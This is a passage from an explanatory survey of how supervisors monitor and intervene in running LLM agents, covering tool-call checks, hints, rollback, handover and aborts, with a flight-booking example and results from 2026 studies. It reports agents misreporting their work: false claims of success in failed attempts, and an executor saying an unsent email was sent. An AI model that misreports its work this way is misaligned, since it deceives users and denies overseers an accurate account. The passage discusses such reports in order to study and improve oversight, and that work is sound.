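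It helps if the agent has a way to admit failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, the function that ends an attempt includes a field for whether the agent believes it succeeded. In the three configurations reported, agents falsely claimed success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts. An attempt can also run out of steps before the agent reports anything, and *CodeActionBench* counts these missing reports separately from wrong ones.

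Some coding products let developers add a completion check. For example, Claude Code supports "stop hooks", which run when the agent is about to finish. A hook can run the project's tests or ask a model whether the task is complete. If the hook blocks the stop, the agent receives the reason and continues. A condition that can never be met could keep the agent working indefinitely, so the hook also receives a flag showing whether the agent is still running because an earlier stop was blocked.

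### The flight agent's final message

AgentFlow's verifier and VLAA-GUI's judge would probably respond differently to the executor's false report at step 8 of the flight run.

Suppose the mail tool returns only "Draft saved", and AgentFlow's verifier returns *v* = 0 with a note that the email is still unsent. The planner then has the email sent, so the verifier's input now includes a paid booking and a sent confirmation. If it returns *v* = 1, the user receives a confirmation for a Saturday flight, which is the wrong date. The verifier could have been right to return *v* = 0 the first time without detecting the date error, because the unsent email was enough to justify that verdict.

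VLAA-GUI's judge has to find evidence for each requirement:

| Requirement | Evidence in the trace | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | Flight 482 is direct | Yes |
| Friday, 11 December | Seat held and paid for on 12 December | No |
| Cheapest direct flight that day | Friday fare of $248; the executor bought a Saturday seat | No |
| Under $300 | $265 paid | Yes |
| Confirmation emailed | Draft saved | No |

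If the judge follows its prompt, it rejects the claim and reports both the wrong date and the unsent email, but by then the executor has already paid for the seat.

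## Judging whether tools are used correctly

To prevent the $265 payment, the supervisor has to judge the executor's tool calls during the run, because rejecting the final message doesn't get the money back.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example from a flight booking | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Joins a waiting list although seats are free | The query and earlier results |
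| Wrong argument | Holds a seat for 12 December | The query |
| Wrong order | Pays before entering the passenger details | A rule and the record of earlier calls |
| Required call left out | Never sends the email | The query and the record of earlier calls |
| Unnecessary call | Books a hotel as well | The query |
| Misread result | Treats "$312 so far" as the lowest fare and gives up | The tool's result and the executor's next step |

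Software can catch some wrong tool choices and arguments without reading the query. Every tool has a schema, a formal description of its name and arguments. The "Schema Gate" in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) rejects a call if a required argument is missing, has the wrong type, or has a value that isn't permitted.

A supervisor can also check the order of tool calls against written rules. ToolPulse, the monitoring system built by Yang and colleagues, has a rule against editing a file that the agent hasn't viewed. Checking this rule requires a record of earlier calls but no language model. The rule fired 86 times in 1,080 bug-fixing runs, and in 41 of those cases the agent then viewed the file before editing it again.

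The other errors often cause no error message. *RubricRefine* (2026), which presents a method for checking tool calls that agents write as code, notes that a call to the wrong tool or with an invented value can still run to completion.

### Why the wrong date passes

At step 4 of the flight run, the executor asks to hold a seat on flight 482 for 2026-12-12. Five checks would treat this call differently:

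| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The date is present and in the right format | Pass |
| Plausibility | The date is real and in the future | Pass |
| Preconditions | The flight runs that day and has a free seat | Pass |
| Origin of values | The date comes from the query or a tool's result | Probably fail |
| Query | The date is the Friday the user asked for | Fail |

*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, uses a language model to check whether calls are plausible. The model receives the call and the tool's schema, checks that formats are correct and values are in sensible ranges, and accepts the call if it is unsure. It doesn't receive the user query, so even a stronger model would accept a valid date such as 12 December when the user had asked for a different one.

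*RubricRefine* checks where values come from. It would probably flag this date, because the executor had searched only for 11 December. But if the executor had made its mistake at step 1 and searched for the 12th, the date at step 4 would match the search results and pass. Only comparing the date with the query catches the error in both cases.

### Errors that show up later

Wrong arguments and missing calls are common causes of failure. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 83 failed runs by a Qwen3.7-max agent on the banking tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under company rules. For each run, they used the benchmark's list of required actions to find the earliest one that the agent got wrong or left out.

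A wrong or missing tool action caused 78 of the 83 failures (94%). The agent used a wrong argument or procedure in 65% of the 83 runs and left out a required action in 29%. The other five runs failed only because of what the agent told the customer.

The first error came a median of four required steps before the end of the run, and at most 26. In 62 of the 78 runs, it came at least one required step before the end. On average, 3.2 more violations followed it. The repair system, AgentTether, therefore traces a failure back through the steps that depend on one another.

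In one run, the customer wanted to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent left out the cheque's amount, so the deposit failed, and the account couldn't be closed while the deposit was outstanding. The request to close the account used the right tool and the right account, so a supervisor that read only that call would have found nothing wrong.

Payment at step 6 of the flight run has the same problem. The executor pays $265 for the seat on hold, which is the price the airline is charging. To see the error, the supervisor has to look back at the hold and compare its date with the query. A missing call is even harder to catch because there is no call to judge. The supervisor has to notice the absence when a later step depends on the call or when the executor proposes to finish.

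The distances suggest that a supervisor often has several steps to catch an error before the run ends. But Zhao and colleagues knew the required actions in advance, and a live supervisor usually doesn't. The figures also come from one model and one set of tasks with strict rules.

### Before or after the call

A supervisor can check a tool call before it runs or after it returns. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into automatic checks, can reject a call before it runs but can only give feedback after it returns. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that later checks can miss silent damage, because a test still passes if it doesn't cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted. Its checks use fixed rules to block commands and file edits that can't be verified. They are designed to catch an agent's mistakes, not to stop an agent that tries to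 get around them.

Checking a tool call after it runs lets the supervisor see what it returned and tell, for example, whether the executor has misread a search result. It makes sense to check searches afterwards, since they are easy to repeat, and to check payments, deletions and outgoing emails beforehand.

A reviewer model can misjudge a tool call when it doesn't see the call's result. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had a second model review each call that GPT-4o proposed. At first, the reviewer often rejected valid calls as incomplete because they contained no results, which caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases. Telling the reviewer explicitly that a tool call needs no accompanying answer reduced this to 8%.

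On tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench, review raised average success from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from the telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell slightly on the airline and retail tasks.

The reviewer seems to have been better at catching broken rules than wrong tool arguments. For example, it stopped an agent from booking a flight before checking that seats were available. With review, violations of company policy fell from 31% to 18% of failures, while argument errors rose from 16% to 18%. Since there were fewer failures overall, argument errors affected about 8% of tasks with or without review. Excessive talking, which the reviewer encouraged, rose from 10% to 27% of failures.

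Ta and colleagues tested o3-mini as a reviewer on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calls. They report that it corrected 36.8% of wrong responses and made 11.7% of correct ones wrong, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3:1. But GPT-4o, the model under review, was right about 90% of the time without the reviewer. At those rates, the reviewer would correct fewer than four responses in every hundred and make more than ten wrong, so accuracy should have fallen sharply. It rose slightly instead, so the two percentages are hard to interpret.

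The pilot study by Yang and colleagues tested reminders that the agent received after a call had returned. These are the results without reminders and with each of the three detectors:

| Model | Bugs fixed without reminders | Bugs fixed with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 of 30 | 21, 22 and 21 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 19 of 30 | 18, 18 and 17 |

Among runs with at least one failed call, the average number of failed calls fell by 5.5–12.8% in five of the six comparisons and rose by 3% in the other. The reminders may have slightly reduced failed calls, but they didn't lead to more fixed bugs. Each condition had only one run per task, so a difference of one or two bugs could easily be due to chance.

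Reducing failed calls is also an imperfect goal, because an agent may run a broken program on purpose to reproduce a bug and get useful information from the error message.

### Checking the plan first

A supervisor can also check a whole plan before the executor calls any tool. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, tested this with a planner, a verifier and an executor. The planner lists the intended calls, their arguments and the earlier steps they depend on. The verifier, a language model, looks for:

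- tools or arguments that don't fit the schema
- values that no earlier step provides
- information that the agent needs but hasn't obtained
- preconditions that the plan doesn't meet
- actions that conflict with the current state.

If it finds a fault, the planner revises the plan, up to five versions. The executor then works from the approved plan but can depart from it.

To measure the effect, a separate program checks the calls the executor actually makes. A call is executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit the schema, the preconditions hold and any values it refers to exist. A prefix is the first *k* calls of a run, and it is executable only if all *k* calls are. The first-error depth is the position of the first call that is not executable.

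Rezaeian and colleagues used 200 tasks each from BFCL and ToolSandbox, which tests tools that change a stored state, and 164 airline and retail tasks from tau3-bench. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Benchmark | Method | Runs with only executable calls | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | No plan | 69% | 61% |
| BFCL | Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| BFCL | Checked plan | 94% | 94% |
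| ToolSandbox | No plan | 74% | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked plan | 48% | 69% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 94% | 63% |
| tau3-bench | No plan | 95% | 43% |
| tau3-bench | Unchecked plan | 93% | 51% |
| tau3-bench | Checked plan | 93% | 46% |

On the first two benchmarks, checking the plan roughly doubled the share of runs without an invalid call, but it didn't raise GPT-5.4's success rate. Executors often recover from an invalid call. With Llama-4 Maverick and unchecked plans on BFCL, 190 of 200 runs contained an invalid call, and 138 of those still succeeded. The other 10 runs all succeeded, so the overall success rate was 74%. With checked plans, it was 79%.

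An agent can recover easily when the environment rejects an invalid call and nothing changes. Checking the plan then mostly reduces the number of failed calls, which matters more if they cost money or need a person to resolve them.

On tau3-bench, checking brought no consistent benefit. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this may be because the user's replies make the plan out of date. GPT-5.4 also had little room to improve, since 93% of its runs with unchecked plans already had no invalid calls. In a follow-up on the same 164 tasks, the five-version check changed that share by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0) and left the success rate unchanged. It added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task.

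Approval itself may also do harm. In one condition of the follow-up, the software sent the executor a message that its plan had passed, although nothing had checked it. Success fell by 7.3 points (95% interval: 1.2 to 14.0). It fell by a similar 8.5 points when GPT-4.1, a weaker model, was the verifier. Perhaps approval makes an executor slower to abandon its plan when circumstances change.

The flight run would get a perfect score for executability, because the airline and the mail tool accepted every call. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still be wrong for the user. A plan to hold a Saturday seat and save a draft could pass all five verifier checks.

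### How accurately models judge tool calls

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well models recognise tool errors. The simplest, *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), has 984 cases in which a model must choose between a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 73–75%, but on the cases from BFCL they scored 41–46%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

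One of those cases involves a copy command that works only inside the current folder. The correct next step is to change folders. Copying the files directly is wrong, although it looks closer to what the user asked for. A preference for such direct calls could explain scores below chance. Some labels may also be doubtful, since GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the three models that helped verify them. However, people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 verified cases.

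A four-billion-parameter model trained to judge tool calls averaged 78.6%. It scored 86.4% on the BFCL cases, after training on other cases from BFCL, and 73.3% on cases from ToolTalk, which it had not trained on. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.0% on ToolTalk. A small specialised judge can be accurate on familiar tools but may do worse on new ones.

A supervisor usually sees one proposed call, with no correct alternative to compare it to. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Misreading a tool's result counts as wrong, while reasonable exploration that makes no progress counts as neutral. Later steps that depend on an error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it, so both the hold and the payment in the flight run would be wrong.

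The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It identified the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to label too many steps as correct, and a supervisor with this bias would miss errors more often than it raised false alarms. The models read complete runs, so supervising a run in progress could be harder.

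In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) used six models as judges, which separately scored tool choice, argument structure, order and coverage of the request. They compared these scores with those of a program that had the correct calls. When requests were vaguely worded and the judges could not see the correct calls, the judges' average agreement with the program ranged from 71% to 84%, depending on which model had made the calls. For any one of those models, agreement differed by less than five percentage points between judges.

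This doesn't necessarily mean the judges were equally good. They were told to give full marks by default, so they all tended to approve the same calls. With half marks as the default, agreement rose by 5.6 points for the weakest model's calls and by at most one point for the three strongest models' calls.

The program that Verma and colleagues used as the reference also compares only argument names, not their values. It would give the hold for 12 December full marks for its arguments because the call includes a date.

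## Ways of intervening in a running agent

A supervisor that detects the Saturday hold at step 4 of the flight run can do anything from sending the agent a one-line hint to ending the run. The table lists eight interventions, ordered roughly by how forceful they are.

| Intervention | What enters the executor's context | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint | "The hold is for Saturday", after the tool's result | A few dozen tokens, plus any model call | The executor ignores it, or follows a wrong hint |
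| Replace an observation | The supervisor's version of the result | A model call | The original details are gone |
| Prescribe the next action | "Hold flight 482 for 11 December" | A model call | The supervisor's mistake becomes the executor's action |
| Undo a step | The earlier context and a note on what failed | Stored checkpoints, repeated work | Effects outside the system remain |
| Replan | A new plan, or a request for one | Abandoned work | The old plan would have worked |
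| Hand over to a stronger model | The new model gets the trace, a summary or only the files | A higher price per token | The new model inherits old errors |
| Ask a human | The user's answer | Waiting | Nobody answers in time |
| Abort | Nothing, or a fresh context after a restart | The work so far | The run would have succeeded |

### Hints and prescribed actions

A hint's position, message role and wording affect whether an agent follows it. Bui found that agents followed OpenDev's standing instructions less in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would quietly stop. OpenDev now adds short reminders just before the next model call and formats them as user messages, because agents followed these more often than system messages. Specific advice, such as reading the file again, worked better than a general request to try again. Bui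 gives no figures for either comparison.

Hints can take very little compute. The supervisor in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) uses fixed rules to add 50–100 tokens telling the agent to change its approach, but the agent may ignore them. *AdaPRA* (2026), a supervisor for data-science agents, makes its hints harder to ignore by requiring the agent to acknowledge each issue in its next step and either act on it or explain in one line why it doesn't apply.

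A hint can also distract a capable executor. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 sends corrective feedback to coding agents. With this feedback, the success rate on a set of real software issues rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

The executor has less room to disagree when the supervisor replaces an observation. According to Lin and colleagues, SupervisorAgent adds a note when it does this, but if the supervisor left out a fare, the executor would have to repeat the search to recover it.

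A supervisor should prescribe only actions it can justify from the query and the trace. *OPRD* (2026), which uses reminders to train coding agents, keeps a reminder only if software can detect its trigger without knowing the correct answer and can verify the requested action. The reminder also must not add a requirement to the task. The instruction "Hold flight 482 for 11 December" would meet these conditions.

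A supervisor can also block an action without suggesting a better one. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety model that reviewed every tool call before it ran. GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 33.7% to 36.2%. The reviewer had only four billion parameters, and the software blocked a call whenever it couldn't parse the reviewer's reply. Such a reviewer probably lowers a strong agent's success rate more because more of the actions it blocks are correct.

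### Undoing steps and replanning

AgentRewind lets an executor return to an earlier point in the run. It saves the conversation and files as a checkpoint at every model call. When the executor decides it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what failed. AgentRewind then restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

In one task, the executor ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six image files that were supposed to stay broken. An executor that continued couldn't recreate them exactly. One that restarted got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. Rewinding to just before the mistake restored the files and kept the repairs.

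With AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for an executor that couldn't rewind. The rate fell to 43.9% when the software restored the conversation but not the files, and to 51.2% without the notes on what had been tried. Rewinding is apparently worse than continuing if the executor remembers an earlier state of its files or forgets what it has tried. After each failed submission, the benchmark also told the executor the first requirement it had missed, and live agents often don't get this feedback.

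AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to external services. If the flight executor rewound to step 3 after paying, its context would no longer contain the payment, but the $265 would still be spent. Unless the note mentioned the payment, the executor might buy a second seat.

Replanning keeps the current state but changes the approach. In one production system, Deng found that 83.3% of the 42 runs in which the agent planned, explored and then planned again succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all 347 runs. Hard tasks may have caused both the replanning and the failures. Still, a supervisor that asks for a new plan should say what was wrong with the old one, or the executor may write the same plan again.

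### Handing over and asking

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, started coding runs with a cheap model and switched to a stronger one partway through. They used Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI. These are averages over seven switching points:

| What the stronger model receives | Claude: success | Claude: cost per task | GPT: success | GPT: cost per task |
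|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, cheap model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Full trace and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Cheap model's summary and edited files | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing but the original task | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Passing the full trace to the stronger model closed less than half of the gap in success between the two models. With the Claude models, it also cost more than discarding the cheap model's work and starting again with Opus. The stronger model seems to continue the weaker one's mistaken approaches, so a supervisor should probably pass on the files and leave out most of the reasoning.

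The switches came at preset points, whereas a supervisor would choose when to switch. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) trained a small statistical model to time the handover. With it, 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks succeeded, compared with 137 for a fixed step at similar cost. The exact step may not matter much, since handing over at nearby steps could work as well.

Asking the user is most useful when only the user knows the answer, such as whether they would accept a $312 fare if nothing cheaper existed. The executor pauses, and the user's reply enters its context as a new message. Waiting can do harm. For example, if the supervisor asks after the executor has put the right seat on a 20-minute hold and the user takes half an hour to reply, the hold will lapse.

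### Aborting

Each additional check raises the chance of aborting a run that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of eventually successful runs continue but stop different runs, only 96% get through both (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Doomed from the Start* therefore sets the thresholds for six checks jointly, so that about 90% of successful runs would survive all of them. In the best case, a text-based crafting game, this saved 60.2% of the tokens. The method reads the executor's internal activations, which providers of closed models generally don't expose.

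The executor's own prediction that it can't finish can also trigger an abort. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping on this prediction saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Length alone is a poor reason to stop. Deng found that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time and therefore switched off a rule that ended long runs.

Aborting a run in order to restart it needs a better predictor. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could partly tell easy tasks from hard ones, but were no better than chance at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. When the original attempt and its replacement shared one token limit, continuing the original beat restarting in 216 of 224 configurations.

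Wang and colleagues got better results by giving the new attempt a fresh budget and access to the old code edits, which it could apply or ignore. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when the new attempt started from scratch. The gain required 43.8% more tokens and an alarm setting that let the monitor abort about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

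### AgentTether's check, decide and inject cycle

AgentTether, the repair system from Zhao and colleagues, combines diagnosis with live supervision. It observes the first run without intervening. If that run fails, AgentTether looks for steps that differ from normal successful behaviour, and a language model writes a diagnosis and guidance for a rerun. The guidance includes the kind of mistake but not the exact values to use. A repair memory records which mistakes earlier reruns have fixed.

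During the rerun, AgentTether acts at two hooks, which are points where its code can step in. One comes after a tool returns but before the executor sees the result. The other comes after the executor writes a text reply but before the system accepts it. At each hook, AgentTether checks four signals:

- *Loop*: the executor repeats a tool call with identical arguments.
- *Intent drift*: the action's embedding is too far from that of the task and guidance. The threshold is strictest for destructive actions, and a language model confirms high-risk cases.
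- *Expectation deviation*: the executor's actions don't match the corrections that the guidance calls for.
- *Structural check*: a required correction is still missing after several steps or before the executor submits its work.

The supervisor then intervenes only if it has one of these signals and support from the guidance or repair memory. A cooldown spaces interventions out, and a separate rule removes repeated reminders. The supervisor chooses the least disruptive response and stops intervening once the executor has made every expected correction.

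AgentTether normally injects a correction by adding it to the tool's result. At the second hook, it instead adds an artificial user message and makes the executor continue.

Suppose the flight run has failed once, and the guidance for the rerun is to match the date to the query and send the email. If the executor holds a Saturday seat again, AgentTether can add a warning to the result of step 4. A warning at step 6 would be too late, because the first hook runs only after the payment has gone through. At step 8, the second hook can reject the final message if the email is still a draft.

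### How advice wears off

Zhao and colleagues tested how long an executor follows guidance that it receives only once, at the start of a rerun. They extracted the requirements and prohibitions from the guidance and counted each of 173 reruns as adherent until its first violation. Adherence fell from 99% at the start to 71% by step 5 and dropped below 50% at step 13. On banking tasks, it dropped below 50% by step 8.

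They explain this by the guidance dropping out of the model's effective attention. The numbers don't establish that, because a run that breaks one instruction never counts as adherent again, so the share of adherent runs can't rise. Of the reruns that were still adherent, roughly 6% committed their first violation at each step up to step 5 and about 4% at each later step, so the risk per step didn't grow as the guidance got further back in the context. But even a steady risk adds up over a long run, so a reminder just before the payment should protect better than a longer message at the start.

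### How many failed runs AgentTether repaired

Qwen3.7-max first attempted 261 tau-bench tasks and failed 123. Each method then had up to three reruns to repair each failure:

| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43.09%) |
| Result of the failed run as feedback | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39.02%) |
| Agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (44.72%) |
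| AgentTether, guidance only | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60.16%) |
| AgentTether with live intervention | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69.11%) |

The full system's repair rate on failed runs was 26.02 percentage points higher than blind retry's. Live intervention accounted for 12.05 points on banking but made little difference on retail and none on airline. It added only 4.65 points on banking with GPT-5.4.

All of these are reruns of tasks that had already failed. The 138 tasks that succeeded the first time never ran under AgentTether, so the results don't measure how often it would make an otherwise successful run fail.

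Among the failed tasks, live intervention repaired 16 that guidance alone had not, but failed on five that guidance alone had repaired. Chance differences between reruns probably explain some of the changes in both directions. On banking, the 13 tasks that improved received an average of 11.3 interventions, and the three that got worse received an average of 29.3. In those three, repeated warnings around a necessary action led the executor to keep replanning instead of carrying it out. A run that is going badly also triggers more warnings, so the higher number of interventions may be partly a result of the poor performance.

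How well live intervention works also depends on the diagnosis that guides it. Without the detector trained on successful runs, the system repaired only 23 banking tasks, one more than blind retry.

### PILOT's supervisor

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that can intervene in a first attempt. It starts one or more executors, called workers. A worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The supervisor receives these messages, along with final results, errors and inactivity alerts. It reads part of a worker's trace only when it needs to diagnose a problem.

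The supervisor can answer, steer or abort the worker. Steering queues guidance for the worker's next turn, so it doesn't stop an action already under way. An abort interrupts the worker immediately. The supervisor can also add procedures and warnings to a shared library of skills and memory, but only workers that start after the update load them.

A supervisor can tell a worker to replan and give it a specific alternative. One worker had to write a program that could beat five others in a game, and it spent over 20 minutes tuning variants that mostly tied. The supervisor told it to "change strategy completely", find a published program and test it against the actual opponents. The worker did so and reached every required win rate.

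PILOT extends Pi, a coding agent without a separate supervisor. These are their success rates when each task starts without lessons from earlier ones:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.1: Pi | GLM-5.1: PILOT | Kimi-K2.6: Pi | Kimi-K2.6: PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 71.9% | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 73.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.8% | 54.7% | 59.1% | 65.1% |

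Xiao and colleagues read the traces of successful Terminal-Bench runs to see where steering had helped. Steering contributed to about three of the successes with GLM-5.1 (2.3%) and about 13 with Kimi-K2.6 (10.6%). With GLM-5.1, PILOT had about 11 more successes than Pi, so most of that gain must come from something else, perhaps from dividing the work between separate contexts. Xiao and colleagues didn't count runs that might have failed because of bad steering.

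The shared library brought larger gains. Over 20 further rounds of the same 89 tasks, the best success rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. These gains are weak evidence of performance on new tasks, because the instructions told the agents to save one skill per task under the task's name, and the system kept only updates from runs that had passed the benchmark's test. Reporting the best round so far also favours lucky rounds.

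### Limits on interventions

Language models tend to step in early. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared how models and people helped a student with reasoning problems. The models intervened in 94% of cases, on average about a quarter of the way through. People intervened in 74%, about three quarters of the way through, and gave away less of the solution.

An intervention budget limits how often a supervisor can act, and a cooldown sets a minimum gap between interventions. OpenDev allows two reminders about unfinished to-do items and three about recovering from errors. *OPRD* limits each type of reminder and the total per case, which prevents many different reminders from adding up. It adds no reminder if none passes its filters. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a monitor that reminds agents to use idle processors waits five minutes between messages.

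A cooldown can block an important warning. If the supervisor had commented on the repeated search at step 2 of the flight run, a five-step cooldown would have suppressed its warning about the Saturday hold at step 4. Warnings about payments and other irreversible actions should therefore be exempt from the cooldown.

Without a limit on interventions, the supervisor can end up in a loop with an executor that doesn't fix the problem. Before OpenDev capped its reminders, some appeared after every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. Suppose the flight agent's mail tool can save drafts but not send them. Each time the executor says it has finished, the supervisor correctly replies that the email is unsent, and the executor, unable to send it, saves another draft.

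A loop detector should therefore count the supervisor's own messages as well as the executor's tool calls. The system also needs a rule for what happens when the budget runs out. OpenDev accepts the agent's judgement and moves on, which in this case would let the false claim about the email reach the user. For a booking, it would be better to end the run and tell the user that the seat is booked but the confirmation is still a draft.

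## When intervention helps and when it harms

A supervisor can make an agent perform worse even when it stays within its intervention budget. Its interventions fix some runs that would have failed but cause failures in others that would have succeeded, and the net effect depends heavily on how often the agent fails without help.

### The threshold condition

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this balance into a simple test. Run an agent on *N* tasks twice, once alone and once with a supervisor, and count the four possible outcomes:

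| | Fails with supervisor | Succeeds with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | *A* | *C* (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | *B* (disruptions) | *D* |

The agent's failure rate on its own is *p* = (*A* + *C*)/*N*. The recovery rate *r* = *C*/(*A* + *C*) is the share of those failures that become successes, and the disruption rate *d* = *B*/(*B* + *D*) is the share of successes that become failures. The supervisor adds *C* successes and removes *B*, so the success rate changes by

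(*C* − *B*)/*N* = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

This is positive only if *p*·*r* > (1 − *p*)·*d*, which rearranges to

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

The condition follows from arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs used to measure *r* and *d*. It becomes a prediction when a developer estimates the rates on a few tasks and applies them to others. The developer has to measure both rates because overall accuracy may not reveal them. For example, SupervisorAgent's unchanged accuracy on GAIA doesn't show what either rate was.

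Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, with an agent based on the small model Qwen-3-8B. They measured *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56, which gives

threshold = 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

predicted change = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045.

The supervisor ruined more than half of the successful runs but still raised the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points, because few runs were successful to begin with. For a hypothetical agent with the same *r* and *d* that fails only 43% of the time, the success rate would fall from 57% to about 30%, a change of 0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 ≈ −0.27.

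The pilot's disruption rate is a rough estimate because so few runs succeeded without the supervisor. The published figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the supervisor, and nine of those 16 failed with it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77, which would put the threshold between 0.73 and 0.87.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The supervisor in these tests was a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict from the run so far whether the agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

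When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the system intervened, up to three times per task. It either rolled back the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the critic had predicted failure. The standard warning included a request to reconsider the approach but no explanation of what was wrong. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, using each method with raw risk scores and with scores calibrated to match observed failure rates.

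They tested three agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several articles, 30 GAIA questions and 202 ALFWorld tasks:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
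| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 had the largest drop on HotPotQA, losing 26 points with rollback and slightly more with warnings. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated interventions used up its steps.

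The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on the full set of ALFWorld tasks with warnings and raw scores. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement but not its size. Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1.1 to 2.1 on the full set. The agent failed more often on the full set (94%), which would imply a gain of about 8 points if *r* and *d* were the same as in the pilot.

In a comparison with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, interrupting the agent seems to have caused most of the harm, and better timing made little difference. The success rate was 51% when the critic chose when to roll back and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. The best of six risk thresholds reached 54%, below the 57% without any intervention.

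The critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one set of 100 runs, it intervened at least three times in 78, although the agent working alone would have failed only 42 of the tasks. At least 36 of those 78 runs would therefore have succeeded without intervention. AUROC measures whether the critic ranks cases correctly, and even a good ranking produces many false alarms if the threshold for intervening is too low.

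### Interrupting a correct answer

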